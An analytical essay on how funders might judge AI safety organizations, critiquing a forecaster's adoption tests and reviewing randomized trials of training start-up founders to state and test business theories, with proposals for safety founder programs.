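### Useful work that fails the test

Forethought studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. In its fundraising appeal, it says its research has fed into AI companies' plans, influenced the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, and helped start a venture capital fund focused on safety. Even if new research has all of these effects again, Forethought will fail FutureSearch's test unless two official documents cite that research as a reason for doing something. The test could miss advice that a company takes over the phone, because the company has no need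 to write it down.

Some other groups could miss their targets for similar reasons. Anthropic named Docent, a Transluce tool, in the documentation for Claude 4, but FutureSearch found no mention of Transluce's tools in the main model documents from Anthropic or OpenAI since then. The forecaster believes many developers use the tools privately. Legislators may keep citing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known report, but those citations won't count because the report came out before August 2026.

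FutureSearch repeatedly justifies low probabilities on the grounds that official bodies rarely credit outside groups. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because an AI system wrote the rationales and they don't include a count of how often officials credit the work they use. It also depends on what counts as credit. FutureSearch gives the Tarbell Center a 78 percent chance of two citations in government proceedings without any further donation, and Forethought a 12 percent chance of two citations as a basis for action. The stricter wording for Forethought probably explains some of the gap, so the probabilities don't rank the groups fairly.

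A donor should therefore learn much more from a pass than from a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useful project has a 20 percent chance of passing such a test and a useless one has a 5 percent chance. If the donor initially thinks a project is 50 percent likely to be useful, a pass raises that probability to 80 percent, and a failure lowers it only to 46 percent. A donor who stopped funding every project that failed would drop most of the useful ones.

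A funder could reduce this problem by asking users privately. Transluce could name five teams that it believes rely on Docent, and the funder could ask each team what it would do if the tool disappeared. Outsiders couldn't verify the answers, but the funder would be measuring use instead of published credit.

### Adoption without lower risk

Passing an adoption test doesn't show that the later steps in a group's theory will work. If 250 lawmakers sign ControlAI's statements, the group will have persuaded many politicians to take a public position. Some of them then have to vote for a law, the law has to pass, AI companies have to obey it, and it has to prevent a disaster that would otherwise have happened. Voting records could show whether the signers vote for such a law. FutureSearch accepts that adoption is only a proxy for impact. Its forecaster also gives little weight to warning signs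 that don't affect whether the outcome will happen, so a harmful project could get a high probability if its ideas were popular with officials.

Publishing a target also changes what people work toward. ControlAI would get closer to its target of 250 by signing up 100 backbenchers with no interest in AI than by persuading five ministers who could change the law. FutureSearch expects money for Transluce to affect the outcome mainly by helping Transluce promote disclosure standards, which would lead developers who already use its tools to say so publicly. Those standards may be valuable for other reasons, but a donor who saw the probability rise from 21 to 31 percent could easily assume that more developers would use the tools.

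Apollo suggested that auditors keep some details of their tests from developers, who might otherwise train models to pass them. A funder could take a similar approach with ControlAI. It could publish ControlAI's signature target, then choose 20 signatories at random a year later and check whether they had asked a question in parliament, proposed an amendment or voted on an AI bill. ControlAI would know about the check but not which lawmakers it would cover, so it would have a reason to seek supporters who intend to act.

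## Trials that taught founders to state and test their theories

The best evidence on whether founders benefit from writing down and testing a theory comes from ordinary businesses. Since 2016, Arnaldo Camuffo and Alfonso Gambardella of Bocconi University and their colleagues have run several randomized trials. All the founders received business training, but only some were taught to treat their business idea as a scientific theory.

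### The first trial

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), by Camuffo, Cordova, Gambardella and Spina, reported the first results, from 116 Italian start-ups followed for about a year. The Innovation Growth Lab, which helped pay for the later research, describes the course as lasting four months, with five four-hour lectures and five one-hour mentoring sessions. Everyone learned to map out a business model, interview customers and use a basic version of the product to see whether people would pay for it.

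The treated founders also learned to write hypotheses that could turn out to be false, and to set a threshold in advance for judging each one. The control founders could use the same tools however they liked. The trial therefore tested what this training added to a good ordinary course.

Within nine months, 49 percent of the treated founders had switched to a different idea at least once, compared with 21 percent of the control group. The treated firms had higher average revenue, although they were no more likely to have any revenue. About 40 percent of the treated founders gave up, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Those percentages represent 24 and 20 firms, according to slides from the Innovation Growth Lab, and a difference of four firms could easily be chance.

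### Four trials combined

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined the first trial with three new ones, covering 759 firms in total. The London trial also included more established small firms. Each instructor taught both treated and control classes, and the researchers kept the two groups apart to stop them sharing material. Research assistants then phoned the founders about every four weeks, for nine months in London and up to 16 months elsewhere.

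One London participant, who sold consumer electronics, had a theory that customers don't understand technology and only want to solve a specific problem. He predicted that products would sell better if he advertised them as solutions, and tested this by advertising some memory cards as cards for particular devices. These sold much better than the cards he advertised in the usual way, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

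The table shows how the treated firms differed from the control firms. A major change, which the researchers call a radical pivot, means a new kind of customer or a new reason for customers to buy. The number in brackets is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Chance of giving up | Major changes per firm | Revenue per firm |
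|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (0.65) | +0.26 (0.02) | +€10,799 (0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (0.04) | +0.01 (0.86) | +€1,517 (0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (0.08) | −0.47 (0.19) | +€3,254 (0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (0.04) | −0.04 (0.59) | +€12,228 (0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (0.001) | −0.05 (0.49) | +€6,999 (0.03) |

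The most convincing effect is that trained founders were more likely to give up. All four trials found an increase, and the combined p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16 percentage points. About a third of all the firms gave up during the trials, so an increase of 10 points is substantial.

The main result of the first trial was that treated founders changed direction more often, but this did not recur in any of the other trials. In the combined data, Camuffo and colleagues found that treated firms were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one major change and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. They describe this as focused pivoting, in which founders change direction "once or twice", but their estimate for exactly two changes was too imprecise to support "twice". They also developed their explanation for the pattern after seeing the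 results, although the training teaches founders to make their predictions first. Connell and Kubisch would call that weak evidence.

FORRT's *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the 2024 paper as a successful replication of the 2020 one. That label overstates how well the result on changes of direction replicated. The two papers' research teams also overlap. FORRT lists no attempts to replicate the 2024 paper, though it warns that there may be some nobody has added to the atlas.

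The revenue result is positive in every trial but fragile. The confidence interval for the combined estimate runs from roughly €700 to €13,300. Many of the firms earned nothing, while one earned nearly €1.5 million, which alone raised the average for its half of the sample by about €3,900. The researchers wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that among the top quarter of earners, treated firms made €28,000 more on average. Spread across all the firms, that gain is €7,000 per firm, which is the entire average effect. The training may have helped good firms a lot and the rest hardly at all, or the treated group may have had a few more lucky firms.

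### Did founders recognize bad ideas sooner?

Camuffo and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. A founder estimates the probability that the current idea will succeed and commits to it if that probability is above some threshold. Otherwise, the founder switches to the next idea if it seems likely to pass the threshold and gives up if it doesn't.

In this model, the training has two effects. A founder with a theory can rank ideas before trying them and start with better ones, which the researchers call efficient search. The founder also becomes more aware of how the theory could be wrong and demands a higher probability of success, which they call methodic doubt. Efficient search alone would make founders give up less often. Since trained founders gave up more often, the researchers infer that methodic doubt had the larger effect on the decision to give up.

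But training can make founders more demanding without making them better at recognizing bad ideas. Suppose a founder gives an idea a 40 percent chance of success. If the training raises the founder's threshold for pursuing an idea from 30 to 50 percent, the founder will drop this one without having learned anything new about it, whether the idea is good or bad.

To find out which happened, researchers would have to know how the abandoned ideas would have turned out. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2021) tried to estimate this for 377 start-ups from the Milan 2017 and Turin trials in a preliminary draft, *Understanding Probabilistic Reasoning in Entrepreneurship*. If they assumed that the training would not have improved the abandoned ideas, the benefit of dropping bad ideas was offset by the loss of good ones. If they assumed that it would have improved them, the training did more good than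 harm. A later version, *Understanding Probabilistic Reasoning in Innovation* (Novelli, Coali and Gambardella, 2022), reports that treated founders did not wrongly abandon significantly more good ideas than the control group. This is reassuring, but it depends on the model's estimates of what would have happened to those ideas.

Treated firms gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier on average, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the calculation includes all 759 firms, most of which never gave up. The average would be earlier simply because more treated firms gave up at some point.

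Other explanations are possible. Instructors knew which classes were learning the scientific approach and may have taught them with more enthusiasm, although the researchers supervised the sessions. The course may also have made giving up feel more respectable. After the first trial, the researchers asked founders how confidently they would make a drastic decision, such as abandoning a second start-up. On a scale from 1 to 7, the treated founders averaged 4.4 and the control founders 3.2. The difference could come from better judgment or from being told for four months that scientists reject hypotheses.

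*Insights from 132 Startups on the Real Driver of Success* (2026) describes a trial in which trained founders recruited more people with managerial and industry experience. The Turin trial also had 132 firms, so this may be a new finding about the same founders. If so, better teams may explain some of the improvement in revenue.

Camuffo and colleagues checked whether the founders had learned what they were taught. Research assistants asked open-ended questions and scored how scientifically each founder made decisions, from 0 to 5. The training raised the score by only 0.32 points. The researchers used this to estimate that a one-point increase would raise the chance of giving up by 28 percentage points. That estimate assumes the training affected whether founders gave up only by making them more scientific, so it can't rule out the other explanations.

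### Theory compared with testing alone

The Italian and British trials can't separate the value of having a theory from the value of testing it, since the treated founders learned both. *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that tried to separate them. Camuffo and Gambardella were again on the team. The researchers randomly assigned 151 agricultural entrepreneurs in Tanzania to one of two courses, each with 24 hours of teaching. Both courses taught people to test hypotheses with customers, but only one taught them to write a theory first.

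The course used the example of an entrepreneur who wants to sell bottled gas to city households that cook with charcoal. If she relies on testing alone, she lists her assumptions and checks them one at a time with whichever customers are easy to reach. Starting from a theory, she first asks why people still use charcoal. They may not know that gas is cleaner, be unable to afford it, or have nowhere to buy it. Each explanation calls for a different business. She finds that people could afford the gas but not a whole cylinder at once, so she lets them pay as they go.

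Founders in the two groups gave up at similar rates, but those who had also learned to write a theory had higher revenue and profit by the end. They tended to change several connected parts of their business together, which may explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that both courses gave founders useful information about whether to continue. The similar rates don't show this, because the trial had no group without a course to compare against, and the rates would also have been similar if both courses were useless.

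Agarwal and colleagues also discuss criticisms of both methods. Constant testing may steer founders toward ideas that are easy to check and away from groundbreaking ones. Wentworth makes a similar complaint about AI safety funding. Writing a theory takes effort at the start, and founders may become attached to it and miss possibilities it leaves out.

### What carries over to a safety organization

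The founders in these trials could find out whether people wanted a product by trying to sell it. Someone who buys a memory card usually uses it too, and knows within days whether it works. But if a foundation pays for the invented detector group's tool, the user is an AI developer, and the people who benefit are those who avoid a catastrophe. The foundation's money shows that it liked the plan. Neither that money nor compliments from other safety researchers are good evidence that the developer will use the tool, just as praise from an entrepreneur's friends is poor evidence of demand for gas.

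Writing down a theory should work well for AI safety organizations too, because it doesn't depend on having customers. The detector group could ask why developers don't already use tools like its own. They may not trust the results, in which case a blind test would help. They may not want to delay a release, in which case a faster tool would help. Or they may be unable to give outsiders access to their models, in which case a version that their own staff can run would help. A group that hasn't considered these explanations could spend a year improving the tool's accuracy when developers aren't using it because they can't give outsiders access.

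The detector group can also use interviews, though it has far fewer people to interview. A start-up that has talked to ten families can find ten more, but the detector group might have only five developers to approach, and their staff may not be free to say how they decide on releases. The group can still ask the people who run evaluations what they would need to see before using a new tool, and offer them a rough prototype before building the full version.

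Setting thresholds in advance is probably the easiest part of the training to copy, and the detector group's testable plan already includes them. None of the trials measured the effect of thresholds separately from the rest of the training.

The greater willingness to give up is harder to transfer and could do damage in hits-based research, where a good project may have a 5 percent chance of success. A founder who learned to demand a 50 percent chance would abandon nearly all such projects. Founders can avoid this by applying thresholds to individual tests and accepting a low probability for the plan as a whole. The treated firms did especially well among the top earners, which is mildly encouraging because excessive caution might have made them miss their biggest successes. But the trials lasted 16 months at most, which is short for a mathematical research program like Timaeus's.

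A similar trial with safety organizations would have no equivalent of revenue, but it could count how many developers adopted each group's tools.

### What founder programs could ask for

Programs that help people start AI safety organizations, such as Catalyze Impact, could teach founders to state and test their theories of change before they hire staff or become attached to a plan. Shimi came to a similar view after running Refine.

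A program modeled on the trials could ask each team to write down why the problem persists, who has to act differently for the team's work to help, and which of its assumptions is most likely to be false. The team would then choose a test of that assumption that it could finish during the program, and state beforehand what result would make it change the plan. If the program asked only for the route to impact, it would leave out the part that distinguished the treated founders from the control group.

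It would be hard to prove that this training helps. In the combined trials, it affected how many founders gave up. A program would need about 700 organizations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that large. With 40 teams, 20 in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of around 40 percentage points or more. Several programs could pool their results over a few years, but they would still struggle to reach 700.

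A small program could still learn something if it measured how teams reason as well as whether they survive. It could randomly assign half of its teams to do the exercise in the first month and half in the fourth, so nobody misses out. At the end of the third month, assessors who didn't know which teams had done the exercise could ask each team what it had tested, what it had found and what it had changed as a result.
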